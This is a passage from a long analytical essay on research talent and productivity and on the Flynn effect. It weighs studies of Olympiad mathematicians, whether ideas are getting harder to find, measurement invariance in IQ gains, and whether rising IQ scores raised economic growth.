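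The differences were largest for exceptional achievements. Gold medallists who went on to a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. This ratio is imprecise because only about nine people in the sample won the prize. The scores reflect training as well as ability, and a teenager's medal may itself help them get into a good university. Still, even among teenagers who were all exceptional at mathematics, higher scores predicted substantially more research.

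### Talent that never reaches research

Contestants from poor countries did much less research than equally high-scoring contestants from rich ones. Those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate. They produced 34 percent fewer publications and received 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that they had gone into other academic fields or visible industry jobs instead.

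If contestants from all low- and middle-income countries had matched those from rich countries, the whole group would have produced about 10 percent more publications and 17 percent more citations. The estimate for publications multiplies each income group's share of contestants by its shortfall:

0.11 × 0.337 + 0.23 × 0.194 + 0.18 × 0.083 ≈ 0.10

The three terms are for low-income, lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. The calculation assumes that the extra mathematicians would not displace others, an assumption that the Soviet episode makes doubtful. But it also leaves out everyone who never reached the Olympiad. Rich countries have about 15 percent of the world's people but supplied 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medallists.

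Studies of inventors also find that ability is only part of what brings people into research. Agarwal and Gaule describe a Finnish study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2017), in which men who scored higher on the army's test of visual and spatial reasoning were more likely to become inventors, though the correlation was fairly weak. Because so few people become inventors, we would expect a weak correlation even if high scorers had much better odds of becoming one than low scorers.

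In the United States, Alex Bell and colleagues (2019) found that children with higher math scores in third grade, at about age eight, were more likely to hold patents later. But children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes, and children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely to do so as children born in Alabama. Bell and colleagues stress the importance of growing up around innovation. If many able children never consider research, a rise in average ability will add fewer inventors than we would expect from the test scores, and a country could get more inventors without raising ability.

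### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The total number of researchers has in fact grown enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured what that growth achieved. They define research productivity as:

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. A country that spends $10 billion on research when these men earn an average of $100,000 has 100,000 effective researchers. If its total factor productivity grows by 2 percent a year, its research productivity is 0.02 percentage points of growth per thousand effective researchers. Dividing by earnings keeps a general rise in pay from looking like a rise in research effort.

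Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, US research effort rose 23-fold, while growth in total factor productivity fell by nearly half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. The 2020 published version describes this as a halving every 13 years, in a passage quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). The United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. Actual effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, which doubles it only every 16 years, and growth slowed.

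These totals could mislead. If each new researcher worked on a new product, the number of researchers per product would stay the same, and so might their productivity. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied particular technologies, of which computer chips are the clearest case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a continuously compounded growth rate of about 35 percent a year. That rate held steady for nearly half a century, while the number of researchers needed to sustain it rose 18-fold. Research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year over some 43 years.

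"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell by around 5 percent a year in work on raising crop yields and on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 percent of the firms studied, though the firm data are of lower quality. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up study that found the same pattern outside the United States.

### Objections to the measure

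The most common objection is to Bloom and colleagues' use of percentage growth to measure research output. An OECD review of the debate gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year. Some critics argue that ideas did not get harder to find in this period, because the same effort kept producing the same gain. But 1.5 bushels is 1.5 percent of a yield of 100 and only 1.1 percent of a yield of 142, so research productivity fell by Bloom and colleagues' measure.

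Counting absolute gains also gives odd results. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years for 43 years, it grows about three-million-fold, and the yearly gain grows in the same proportion. By that standard, chip researchers became more than 100,000 times as productive. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Their measure is the relevant one for economic growth, which economists measure in percentages, but it does not show that researchers now have fewer or worse ideas.

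Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the same period's researchers, although research can take decades to pay off and old knowledge loses value. If research effort grows steadily, a fixed delay has little effect on the conclusion, since using the researchers of twenty years earlier changes the level of research productivity but not its rate of decline. Obsolescence is a more serious problem. When pests adapt to a resistant crop, breeders must work just to keep yields from falling, and the measure omits the losses they prevent.

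A recent challenge measures ideas by patents. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a study of US firms over 45 years, in which patents per unit of research input rose. The study also found a fairly steady link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its output per worker, which counts against the explanation that firms are patenting smaller advances. If the result holds up, part of the slowdown lies in turning inventions into economic growth.

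The aggregate figures also cannot show whether research productivity fell because problems got harder or because researchers duplicated more of one another's work. If duplication is common enough that λ in the semi-endogenous model is 0.5 instead of 1, a 23-fold increase in researchers raises useful effort less than fivefold, and the fall in research productivity shrinks from 41-fold to between eight- and ninefold. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so fast in chips because research effort there grew so fast.

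### Posts, equipment, attention and difficulty

Able researchers need both jobs and equipment. The Soviet episode shows that universities add posts slowly. Soviet science had little money for fields that required experiments or machines, so Soviet mathematicians did relatively little computer science as late as the 1980s, and greater ability would not have made up for the missing computers.

Other researchers also have to notice a discovery before they can build on it. In January 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had detected a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary. Soviet rockets had detected the same belt in 1959, and English translations of the Soviet reports had appeared in 1960 and 1961. Borjas and Doran, who recount the episode, think the émigrés could also crowd out Americans by competing with them for limited attention. When more good papers appear than specialists can read,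 some that would once have been read are missed.

The difficulty of the remaining problems may be the hardest limit to remove. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams. He argued that researchers must learn more and more before they can add anything new, which should give people who learn quickly an advantage. But if research effort has to double every 13 years, making every researcher 10 percent more effective would offset the rising difficulty for less than two years.

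## What rose when IQ scores rose

Twentieth-century IQ scores, taken at face value, imply that each generation of workers and researchers was far more able than the last. In 1984, a Dutch researcher sent Flynn data showing large gains among Dutch men within a generation. In 1987, Flynn published results for 14 nations, where scores had risen by 5 to 25 points in a generation, with a median of 15.

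*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, covering almost four million people and the years 1909 to 2013. Scores on full test batteries rose by 2.8 points a decade, or nearly 30 points over the whole period. By 2013 norms, the average person in 1909 would score only a little above 70, a common cut-off for intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that nearly half the population of 1909 was intellectually disabled, so at least part of the gain must be something other than a rise in general intelligence.

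The size of the gain depends on the type of test. Psychologists distinguish fluid tests, which people can solve by reasoning with almost no prior knowledge, from crystallised tests, which draw on knowledge.

| Type of test | Example | Points per decade, whole period | Points per decade, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Continue a number series | 4.1 | 2.2 (1985–2013) |
| Full battery | Average of several subtests | 2.8 | 2.3 (from the mid-1970s) |
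| Crystallised | Vocabulary | 2.1 | 0.4 (1987–2011) |

Scores on spatial tests, such as mentally rotating an object, rose by 3.0 points a decade. The pace of gains in scores on full test batteries also varied over time, from less than 1 point a decade in the early twentieth century to about 7 from the 1920s to 1935, about 2 from 1935 to 1947, and 3 from 1947 to 1976.

Scores have since fallen in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found declines in seven European countries. Northwestern University's *Americans' IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023) describes a large American sample in which scores for verbal reasoning, visual puzzles, and letter and number series fell between 2006 and 2018, while scores for mentally rotating objects rose from 2011.

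### Did general ability rise?

Tests of measurement invariance can help show whether a gain in scores is a gain in general ability. Suppose an IQ test has three parts: vocabulary, arithmetic and matrices, which are grids of abstract figures with one figure missing. For each part, psychologists estimate an equation:

average score = a + b × average general ability

Here *a* is the average score of people at a reference level of general ability, and *b* is how much the score rises with that ability. Invariance requires *a* and *b* to be the same in both generations.

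Suppose people whose general ability is one standard deviation higher answer 6 more vocabulary questions, 5 more arithmetic questions and 4 more matrix questions correctly. If the next generation's general ability is half a standard deviation higher, its average scores should rise by 3, 2.5 and 2 questions. If vocabulary and arithmetic scores instead stay the same and matrix scores rise by 6, no change in general ability fits the pattern. The *a* for matrices has risen, which means younger people do better on matrices than older people with the same general ability.

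The same method can expose a false decline. French adults' scores on the Wechsler test, a standard adult IQ battery, fell between 1999 and 2009, which seemed to show a loss of ability. A reanalysis found that the fall came from particular questions that worked differently for the later group.

In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004), Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues applied the method to five sets of scores. Three were Dutch: an adult test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from earlier studies by other researchers. Measurement invariance between generations clearly did not hold. Some subtests had shifted as the matrices do in the example, but others had not. The gain therefore cannot be entirely a rise in the abilities the tests were designed to measure, though some of it may be real.

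Norway's data are particularly useful because its armed forces have given young men the same test of matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning every year since 1954. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the rise in scores until 1993 came mainly from matrices, and the later fall mainly from the word and number tests. They attribute neither change to the general factor, and they caution against using raw scores to compare generations without allowing for changes in how the test works.

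Keeping a test unchanged also has a weakness, because words fall out of use. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of conscript testing, mentions two proposed causes of the decline in Norwegian scores: outdated vocabulary questions and people's reliance on digital tools for arithmetic. Young men lose nothing of economic value by not knowing obsolete words, but those who can't do arithmetic without a phone have lost a real skill, even if their employers may no longer need it.

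Fox and Mitchum (2013) propose that scores on matrix puzzles rose so much because later generations learned a different approach to analogies. To solve a hard matrix, a person must see that two figures play the same role in a pattern even when they look nothing alike. From this idea, Fox and Mitchum predicted which puzzles would show the largest differences between generations, and old test records matched their predictions. Most multiple-choice tests don't penalize guessing, and studies of wrong answers found that it also contributed to the gains. However, substantial gains remained after researchers adjusted for guessing, and scores were already rising before multiple-choice tests became common.

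### Austria and Germany

Results from Austria and Germany do not follow the Norwegian pattern. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, compared 1,392 people who took the same Austrian test in 2005, 2011 or 2018. Scores rose on all six subtests. The increase between 2005 and 2018 was equivalent to about 14 IQ points in numerical reasoning and 3 in verbal comprehension. Individual questions worked the same way in 2011 and 2018, so the gains between those years look like real improvements in what each subtest measures. (The 2005 answers to individual questions were not available, and the 2005 sample did not match the population in age and sex.)

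Andrzejewski and colleagues checked whether the questions within each subtest still measured the same skill, while Wicherts and Nordmo asked whether one underlying ability could account for changes across subtests. The findings therefore conflict less directly than it might seem, since people can become better at both number series and analogies without a rise in the general factor.

In Germany, scores fell on the type of reasoning that had driven the Norwegian rise. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) used a figure-sequence test that 19,474 students aged about 15 took alongside PISA. Scores dropped by about 5 IQ points between 2012 and 2022, and the test passed the invariance check.

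Some of that fall may come from the test's move from paper in 2012 to computers in 2018 and 2022. Nearly three quarters of the decline came between 2012 and 2018. Oberleiter and colleagues argue that invariance rules out an effect of the format, but the invariance check only detects questions that became harder relative to the others. If working on a screen made every question harder in the same way, the result would look like a fall in ability.

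Both teams suggest that people are becoming more specialised. A decathlete who trains only for the javelin will throw further and may at first score more points overall. But her javelin results will be a poorer guide to how well she runs, and her total will eventually fall if she neglects the other events. If whole generations specialise, scores on different subtests should become less closely correlated. In the Austrian data, the share of variation that a single factor explained fell only from 90.8 to 89.2 percent, which could be chance. The later *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) found no weakening of the correlations among 204 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers, although most subtest scores rose. The sample was small and highly selected, so this is weak evidence about everyone else.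 An earlier Austrian analysis found a significant weakening, of up to 7 percent.

### Brothers in the same family

Some researchers have blamed the recent declines on genes, arguing that less able parents have more children and that better schools and health care hid the effect for decades. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this explanation in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using military test scores for most Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991.

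The test relies on full brothers having the same parents. If scores changed only because different kinds of families were having children, the average would change from year to year, but younger brothers would not do systematically better or worse than older ones after adjusting for birth order. Immigration likewise changes the mix of families but not the difference between two brothers.

Average scores rose among men born up to 1975 and fell among those born later, and the brothers' scores followed the same pattern. Men born in 1975 took the test in about 1993, the year Nordmo and colleagues say the rise ended.

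How closely the trends within and between families matched depended on the method. In *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) first found a much smaller decline within families than between them. Their second method used families whose first two children were boys and corrected for three things: the tendency of a high scorer's brother to score closer to average, changes over time in the gap between older and younger brothers, and missing scores, since the missing men in the later years tended to have low-scoring brothers. With these corrections, the two trends coincided. The direction of change is therefore better established than the claim that genes played no part. But Bratsberg and Rogeberg also found that less able men had fewer children than others.

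Environmental causes can include the test itself. An outdated vocabulary question would lower a younger brother's score, just as worse teaching would. The Norwegian study therefore shows that something in the brothers' environment changed, but it does not show that their general ability changed.

### The skills employers paid for

One possible environmental cause is the economy. If employers start to pay more for reasoning and less for knowledge, parents, schools and young people have a reason to shift their effort toward reasoning. Hermo and colleagues tried to measure this shift using data on nearly all Swedish men born between 1962 and 1975, who answered the same 40 reasoning and 40 vocabulary questions at enlistment. The men had to draw conclusions from statements full of negations and conditions on the reasoning test, and find synonyms on the vocabulary test.

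Hermo and colleagues ranked every man against those born in 1967. Between the first and last birth years, the average rank rose by 4.4 percentile points in reasoning and fell by 2.9 in vocabulary. If scores follow a normal curve, these changes equal a gain of about 2.3 IQ points and a loss of about 1.5. The researchers then estimated from tax records how much each skill added to earnings between the ages of 30 and 55:

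| Extra earnings per percentile point | Men born in 1962 | Men born in 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.48% | 0.40% |
| Vocabulary | 0.16% | 0.09% |

The returns to both skills fell, so these men had less financial incentive to acquire either. If the model included only reasoning, it would imply that something else, such as better health, had caused the whole gain. But the return to vocabulary fell proportionally much further, so the return to reasoning rose from three times the return to vocabulary for the oldest men to more than four times for the youngest.

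In the model, each generation has a limited budget of time and effort, which families and schools divide between the two skills to maximise lifetime earnings. The central equation is:

ln(reasoning / vocabulary) = ε × ln(return to reasoning / return to vocabulary) − ln(cost of reasoning / cost of vocabulary)

The elasticity of substitution, ε, here measures how readily people move effort from one skill to the other. The cost of a skill is how hard it is to acquire. Hermo and colleagues assume that the relative cost of the two skills did not change on average over the period, so the last term drops out of the comparison between the oldest and youngest men. Then ε is the change in the log skill ratio divided by the change in the log return ratio. The log skill ratio rose by about 0.15 and the log return ratio by a little under 0.4, so ε is about 0.38.

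With ε known, they could calculate how scores would have changed if returns had stayed at the level faced by men born in 1962. Reasoning would have risen by 2.8 percentile points instead of 4.4, so changing returns explain the other 1.6 points, or 37 percent of the gain. Vocabulary would have risen by 3.0 points instead of falling, so changing returns explain more than the entire decline.

These results depend on the assumption about how hard each skill is to acquire, which is difficult to test. An earlier Swedish study found that extra schooling improved vocabulary on this test but not reasoning, and the youngest men had 0.4 more years of school than the oldest. If that extra schooling was unrelated to the labour market, it made vocabulary relatively easier to acquire, and the share of the reasoning gain that returns explain rises from 37 to 54 percent. Better nutrition may mean that 37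 percent is too high, because trials of vitamins and minerals have found larger effects on reasoning than on knowledge, which suggests that nutrition could have made reasoning easier to acquire.

The model also assumes that anything else affecting earnings, such as ambition, is related to a man's natural skills only through their market value. Including the military's interview score for personality lowers the explained share to 26 percent. Other changes to the data and methods give shares between 29 and 47 percent. If the vocabulary questions had become outdated and vocabulary had not really fallen, the share would be 23 percent.

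The most debatable choice behind the estimate is comparing the returns to reasoning and vocabulary as a ratio. The difference between them barely changed. The return to reasoning was 0.32 percentage points higher than the return to vocabulary for the oldest men and 0.31 points higher for the youngest. If families respond to the difference, they had little change to respond to. Hermo and colleagues acknowledge that a model based on differences would probably give another answer. They find the ratio more intuitive because people have little reason to keep working on vocabulary once its return is close to zero.

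Evidence from outside the model offers some support. Hermo and colleagues surveyed 716 Swedish parents and found that those with younger children put more emphasis on reasoning relative to remembering facts. Swedish primary school curricula and the mix of jobs also shifted toward reasoning. But younger parents did not remember their own schools stressing reasoning more, and the parents were recruited through Facebook advertisements, so they may not be typical.

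The Swedish results therefore suggest that the economy changed which skills people acquired. They are weaker evidence that economic growth made people more able overall, because the market explanation is that people shifted effort from vocabulary to reasoning.

### Feedback and health

Twin studies attribute much of the variation in adult IQ within a generation to genes. That seemed to leave the environment too little influence to raise scores by 15 points in a generation. William Dickens and James Flynn proposed a solution in 2001. A child with a slight natural advantage in reasoning enjoys puzzles, chooses clever friends and gets into a better school, and each of these improves her reasoning further. Twin studies count all of the resulting advantage as genetic, although much of it came through her environment. The environment can therefore have a large effect on IQ even when genes appear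 to explain most differences.

Dickens and Flynn added a social multiplier, because people also learn from those around them. If each one-point rise in other people's average score raises a person's own score by 0.8 points, an outside change that initially adds 3 points then adds another 2.4, then 1.9, and so on, up to a total of 15. A small outside change, such as slightly more demanding work, could therefore produce a large rise in scores. The same process could also magnify a decline.

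The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the real multiplier is unknown. As Hermo and colleagues note, Dickens and Flynn simulated their model but did not estimate it from data. In 2015, Pietschnig and Voracek found no direct evidence for social multipliers, though they thought the idea could help explain why some types of score rose more than others.

Better health and nutrition are the main rival explanation. The iodine experiments show that removing a single deficiency can add several points to a national average. Gains also slowed during the Second World War, when many people were hungry and under severe stress, although Pietschnig and Voracek did not test whether this caused the slowdown. In several countries, low scorers gained more than high scorers, as we would expect if the worst-fed children benefited most. But that pattern could have other causes. In Denmark, researchers have linked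 it to a school system that concentrates on weaker students.

Nutrition alone explains the timing and pattern of the gains poorly. A cause that acts in early childhood should show up fully in children's scores, but adults gained more than children on fluid and spatial tests. Better nutrition can explain why gains would stop once nearly everyone eats well, but not why Norwegian word and number scores then fell.

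Schooling and technology have similar problems as explanations. School should raise knowledge scores most, yet fluid scores rose about twice as fast. Screens and computers cannot have caused the large gains of the 1920s and 1930s. They also don't fit the rapid gains in rural Kenya, where few families could have owned such devices. *IQ on the Rise* reports that those gains were largest on matrices. Several causes probably contributed, and their relative importance may have changed over the century.

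Economic growth may have been one cause of the rise in scores. Countries where income per person grew faster had larger gains on full IQ test batteries, knowledge tests and spatial tests. On tests of fluid reasoning, where scores rose most, Pietschnig and Voracek found a negligible link with income growth. The positive links do not show which way causation runs.

### What a specific skill is worth

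A gain in IQ scores can be economically useful without being a gain in general ability. If Fox and Mitchum are right, people became better at seeing the same abstract pattern in things that look different, a skill that a programmer or an engineer could use every day. A greater willingness to guess would also raise scores on matrix tests, but it would have almost no economic value. We therefore can't infer from the scores alone how much more productive people became.

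If a generation gains 15 IQ points mainly on matrices, multiplying those points by the wage studies' figure of about 1 percent per point would probably overstate its gain in productivity. Within a generation, a person with a higher IQ is usually better at many things, from vocabulary to arithmetic, but a generation whose gains are mainly on matrices has not improved as broadly.

The Swedish figures allow a more cautious estimate because they show how earnings vary with each skill separately. At the average of the returns for the oldest and youngest men, the gain in reasoning raised earnings by about 1.9 percent, and the loss in vocabulary lowered them by a little under 0.4 percent. The net gain is about 1.6 percent over 13 birth years, or 0.12 percent a year, which is less than half of the 0.3 percent a year in the earlier example of steadily rising ability. Even this estimate assumes that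 a difference in skill between generations affects earnings as much as the same difference between two men of one generation. The estimated returns may also include the effects of other advantages that skilled men have.

The rise in the average score probably also overstates the gain among potential researchers. Earlier work cited in Oberleiter and colleagues' study of pilots found gains nearly twice as large at the lower end of the ability range as at the upper end.

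## Whether growth responded to rising IQ scores

At first, Flynn thought the score gains could not be real gains in intelligence, because nobody had noticed their consequences. In his 1987 paper on 14 nations, his main example was the Netherlands, where 18-year-old men scored about 20 points higher in 1982 than in 1952. On a normal curve, a gain of that size raises the share of people scoring above 150 from 1 in 2,300 to 1 in 44. A country of 14 million would have more than 300,000 potential geniuses, and Flynn thought this should have produced a "cultural renaissance". He looked for reports of one in French and Dutch periodicals and found none. Dutch inventors were also taking out fewer patents than in the 1960s. He concluded that IQ tests measure something only weakly connected with intelligence.

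He was looking rather early, since the men tested in 1982 were about 23 when the paper appeared, and talented people need training and posts before they make discoveries. But those men are now in their sixties, and nobody has described the decades since as a Dutch golden age. Pietschnig and Voracek mention possible signs of rising ability elsewhere: younger top-ranked chess players, better results by younger bridge players, and growing numbers of scientific papers and patents. This is weak evidence, since papers and patents also increase when countries hire more researchers, and young chess players have better training than their predecessors.

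Flynn later changed his mind about what the missing renaissance proved, and came to regard whether IQ gains are intelligence gains as "the wrong question". In a passage from his 2007 book, quoted by a reader in the comments on Econlib, he writes that he had been "under the spell of g". He had kept looking for a rise in general intelligence and overlooked the importance of gains in particular skills. In Cato Unbound's *Shattering Intelligence* (2007), he compares these skills to musical ones. Good pianists usually play the organ well too, but if a generation improved only at the piano, that would still matter to music. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 27.5 points on matrices and 24 on finding similarities, but only 4 on arithmetic and 2 on general information.

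The psychologist Linda Gottfredson disagreed, arguing in *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that height and other biological traits rose along with scores in many countries, which is hard to explain by culture alone.

### Scores and growth side by side

The economist Angus Maddison compiled comparable growth figures for many countries in *The World Economy* (2001). The table compares four of these figures with Pietschnig and Voracek's score gains, which are based on pooled results from full IQ batteries in many countries.

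| | 1870–1913 | 1913–50 | 1950–73 | 1973–98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (growth in income per person, % a year) | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| United Kingdom | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| France | 1.5 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Netherlands | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| IQ gains (points a decade) | no tests | under 1, then 7, then 2 | 3 | 2 to 3 |

Growth fell in all four countries after 1973, by more than half in France, while scores kept rising almost as fast as before. The fastest score gains came between the 1920s and 1935, a period that includes the worst years of the Great Depression.

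But the comparison has to allow for a delay, because the people in these samples were 17.5 years old on average. The average worker's score rises as young people replace those who retire. If a career lasts 45 years, it rises each year by one forty-fifth of the gap between new workers' scores and retiring workers' scores, so a short burst of gains among young people raises the workforce's average over several decades. The average worker's score would have risen by about 0.3 points a year in 1950, 1973 and 1995, based on Pietschnig and Voracek's figures. Rising scores therefore explain neither the postwar boom nor the slowdown that followed it.

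The United States is the most useful case, because the other three countries were partly catching up with it. Its growth averaged 2.2 percent between 1950 and 1998, 0.4 percentage points more than before 1913. We do not know whether ability was flat before 1913, because there were no tests, and Flynn thinks the British gains go back at least to 1900. But the 0.4 points roughly indicate how much faster the leading economy grew after scores began to rise, whatever caused the increase.

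### What 0.3 points a year should have done

The wage studies and the country comparisons make very different predictions for a workforce whose average IQ rises by 0.3 points a year:

| Effect of one more IQ point | Added to annual growth at the start | Added after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher output (individual wages) | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 6% higher income, all at once | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
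| 6% higher income, reached gradually | almost nothing | 1.1 points |
| 0.11 points faster growth, permanently | almost nothing | 1.65 points |

The first two rows show level effects that recur each year, so growth is higher than it would otherwise be but doesn't accelerate. Once capital has adjusted, the first row's 0.3 points become 0.45.

The third row is closer to what Jones and Schneider had in mind. In their regressions, an extra IQ point initially adds 0.12 percentage points to growth, and this boost fades by about 2 percent a year as the country approaches its new income. With IQ rising 0.3 points a year, the new boosts more than offset the fading of earlier ones, and after fifty years growth is 1.1 percentage points higher.

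The last row assumes no fading. Fifty years of gains add up to 15 IQ points, which at 0.11 percentage points of growth per IQ point would have raised American growth by 1.65 points, from 2 percent to 3.65 percent. An abstract of Jones and Schneider's working paper gives a slightly larger coefficient, 0.13, which would have raised growth to almost 4 percent.

Nothing like this happened. If a one-point IQ gain over time affects growth as much as a one-point difference between countries, the record rules out the permanent growth effect at the frontier and is strong evidence against the gradual version. Either effect could still be real only if some other force slowed growth by just enough, over the same decades, to hide it.

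An immediate 6 percent effect is harder to dismiss, because it predicts no acceleration once the gains are under way. But it leaves little growth for other causes to explain. Over fifty years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies income by 2.7. Fifteen IQ points at 6 percent each would multiply it by about 2.5, so more machines, better techniques and everything else would have raised income by only about 10 percent in half a century. The United States was already growing at 1.8 percent a year before 1913, so for the 6 percent figure to be right, most of the older sources of growth would have had to disappear just as scores began to rise.

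The growth record is consistent with both the wage-based figure and no contribution at all. American growth changed by half a percentage point between 1950–73 and 1973–98, and a steady contribution of 0.3 points cannot be detected among swings of that size.

*Future Cognitive Ability*, a forecast by Rindermann and Pichelmann (2015), uses a fixed $810 of extra output per person per year for each IQ point. At an income of $50,000, a gain of 0.3 IQ points a year would then add about 0.5 percentage points to annual growth. At $15,000, roughly the American level in 1950, the same gain would add 1.6 percentage points. An IQ point was probably not worth three times as large a share of income in 1950, which suggests that a dollar figure estimated by comparing countries at one time should not be applied to earlier periods.

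None of this refutes the country estimates as descriptions of catch-up growth, the only kind that Garett Jones tested.

The puzzle is also smaller for achievement scores, which Hanushek and Woessmann used, than for IQ. Flynn compared the IQ gains with results from the US national school assessments. From the early 1970s to about 2000, fourth and eighth graders gained the equivalent of almost 4 IQ points in reading and almost 7 in mathematics. Twelfth graders gained almost nothing in reading and nothing in mathematics. If growth depends on what pupils know when they leave school, there was hardly any improvement in those years that could have raised it.

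### Rindermann and Becker's contrary result

The main evidence that growth responded to rising IQ scores comes from Rindermann and Becker's *FLynn-effect and economic growth* (2018). They took Pietschnig and Voracek's score gains for up to 28 countries, divided into 262 periods between 1909 and 2013, and compared each gain with growth in income per person in the same period and 5, 10, 15 and 20 years later. They then tested, in 13 countries with at least three periods each, whether a country grew faster after its own scores had risen faster. Like Hanushek and Woessmann's comparison over time, this second test removes the effect of lasting differences between countries.

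Gains in IQ scores were positively correlated with economic growth in every analysis, most strongly when growth followed the gains by 5 to 15 years. The correlations at those delays were 0.25 to 0.44 in the first analysis and 0.46 to 0.77 in the second. Rindermann and Becker conclude that cognitive ability contributes to wealth.

Catch-up growth could produce much of this pattern. According to Pietschnig and Voracek, earlier studies found the strongest score gains in Austria, France, Germany, Israel, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands and Spain, and weaker ones in Australia, Brazil, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Apart from Kenya, the countries in the first group were mostly well behind the United States in 1950 and grew very fast until 1973. Most of those in the second group started out richer and grew more slowly. Rindermann and Becker controlled for previous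 wealth, and the relation remained. But income in 1950 doesn't reliably predict how fast a bombed country with experienced engineers can recover. Some countries also don't fit the pattern. Kenya's scores rose rapidly while its income per person stagnated, and Ireland had weaker score gains but later had the fastest growth in western Europe.

Comparisons within countries cannot rule out causes that change over time, and there were many in the middle of the twentieth century. War cut rations, closed schools and destroyed factories. When it ended, rations rose, schools reopened and factories were rebuilt, so IQ scores and incomes would have recovered together even if neither affected the other.

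The delay of 5 to 15 years is too short for a change in the workforce to have raised growth much, even though it looks like evidence that ability came first. If 17-year-olds gain 3 IQ points and every later cohort keeps the gain, then after ten years these cohorts make up 10 of the 45 age groups at work, and the average worker's score is up by 0.7 points. If each point raises output by 1 percent, that adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. Even at 6 percent per point it adds only 0.4, while growth rates among these countries differed by several percentage points. The effect should also keep building for another 35 years. A shorter delay would make more sense for samples of adults, but only 79 of Pietschnig and Voracek's 271 samples were of adults.

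The 262 periods provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from the same few countries and growth over the next 15 years overlaps with growth over the next 10. Correlations within a country are unreliable when there are only three periods, since three points of unrelated data produce a correlation stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, half the time. An average over 13 countries would be much more reliable if the countries were independent, but most of them went through the same war, boom and slowdown.

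Rindermann and Becker show that IQ scores and economic growth moved together, which any account of the Flynn effect has to explain. Pietschnig and Voracek had already analyzed the same score data with growth as a possible cause of the score gains. The correlations are consistent with growth raising scores or with scores raising growth.

### Growth as the cause of rising scores

If prosperity raises IQ scores, steady American growth of 2 percent a year would produce steady gains of about 3 points a decade, and there would be no reason to expect growth to accelerate. The economist Arnold Kling made this case on Econlib in 2004, comparing IQ to height and longevity, which rise gradually as living standards improve. Flynn also argues that economic change set off his social multiplier, as industry demanded more schooling and a larger middle class took up more mentally demanding jobs and hobbies.

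East Germany after 1990 comes closest to an experiment. Marginal Revolution's *The Flynn Effect in East Germany* (2012) reproduces the abstract of a study by Eka Roivainen, who found that East German conscripts gained about 0.5 IQ points a year in the 1990s. Across the 16 German states, score gains between 1990 and 1998 correlated at 0.89 with gains in GDP and at 0.78 with gains in education.

Most of the conscripts were at the start of their working lives, so their scores cannot have caused the growth of the 1990s. The correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the states fall into two blocks. If every eastern state gained a lot on both measures and every western state gained a little, the correlation would be very high even if richer eastern states did no better than poorer ones. Unification also changed much besides income, so something other than growth may have raised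 the scores.

Prosperity cannot fully explain the rise in scores either. Kenyan children's scores rose without it, and Norwegian scores fell after 1993 although the country kept getting richer. According to an article for CEPR, a network of economists, large gains in Sweden are hard to attribute to better health because Swedes were already comparatively healthy.

Gerhard Meisenberg takes the middle position. *Mediators of the IQ effect on economic growth* (Meisenberg, 2014) found that the countries that grew fastest between 1975 and 2009 combined high scores with low starting incomes. If high scores raised income and scores never changed, high-scoring countries would have become rich long ago. Meisenberg explains this by arguing that scores had risen recently, as "both cause and consequence" of economic gains. That is plausible, but his IQ data have a median date of 1990, in the middle of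 the growth they are supposed to explain.

### Why a real gain might not show

Even if growth raised IQ scores, more able workers should in turn have raised output, so that alone doesn't explain why their effect on growth is so hard to see.

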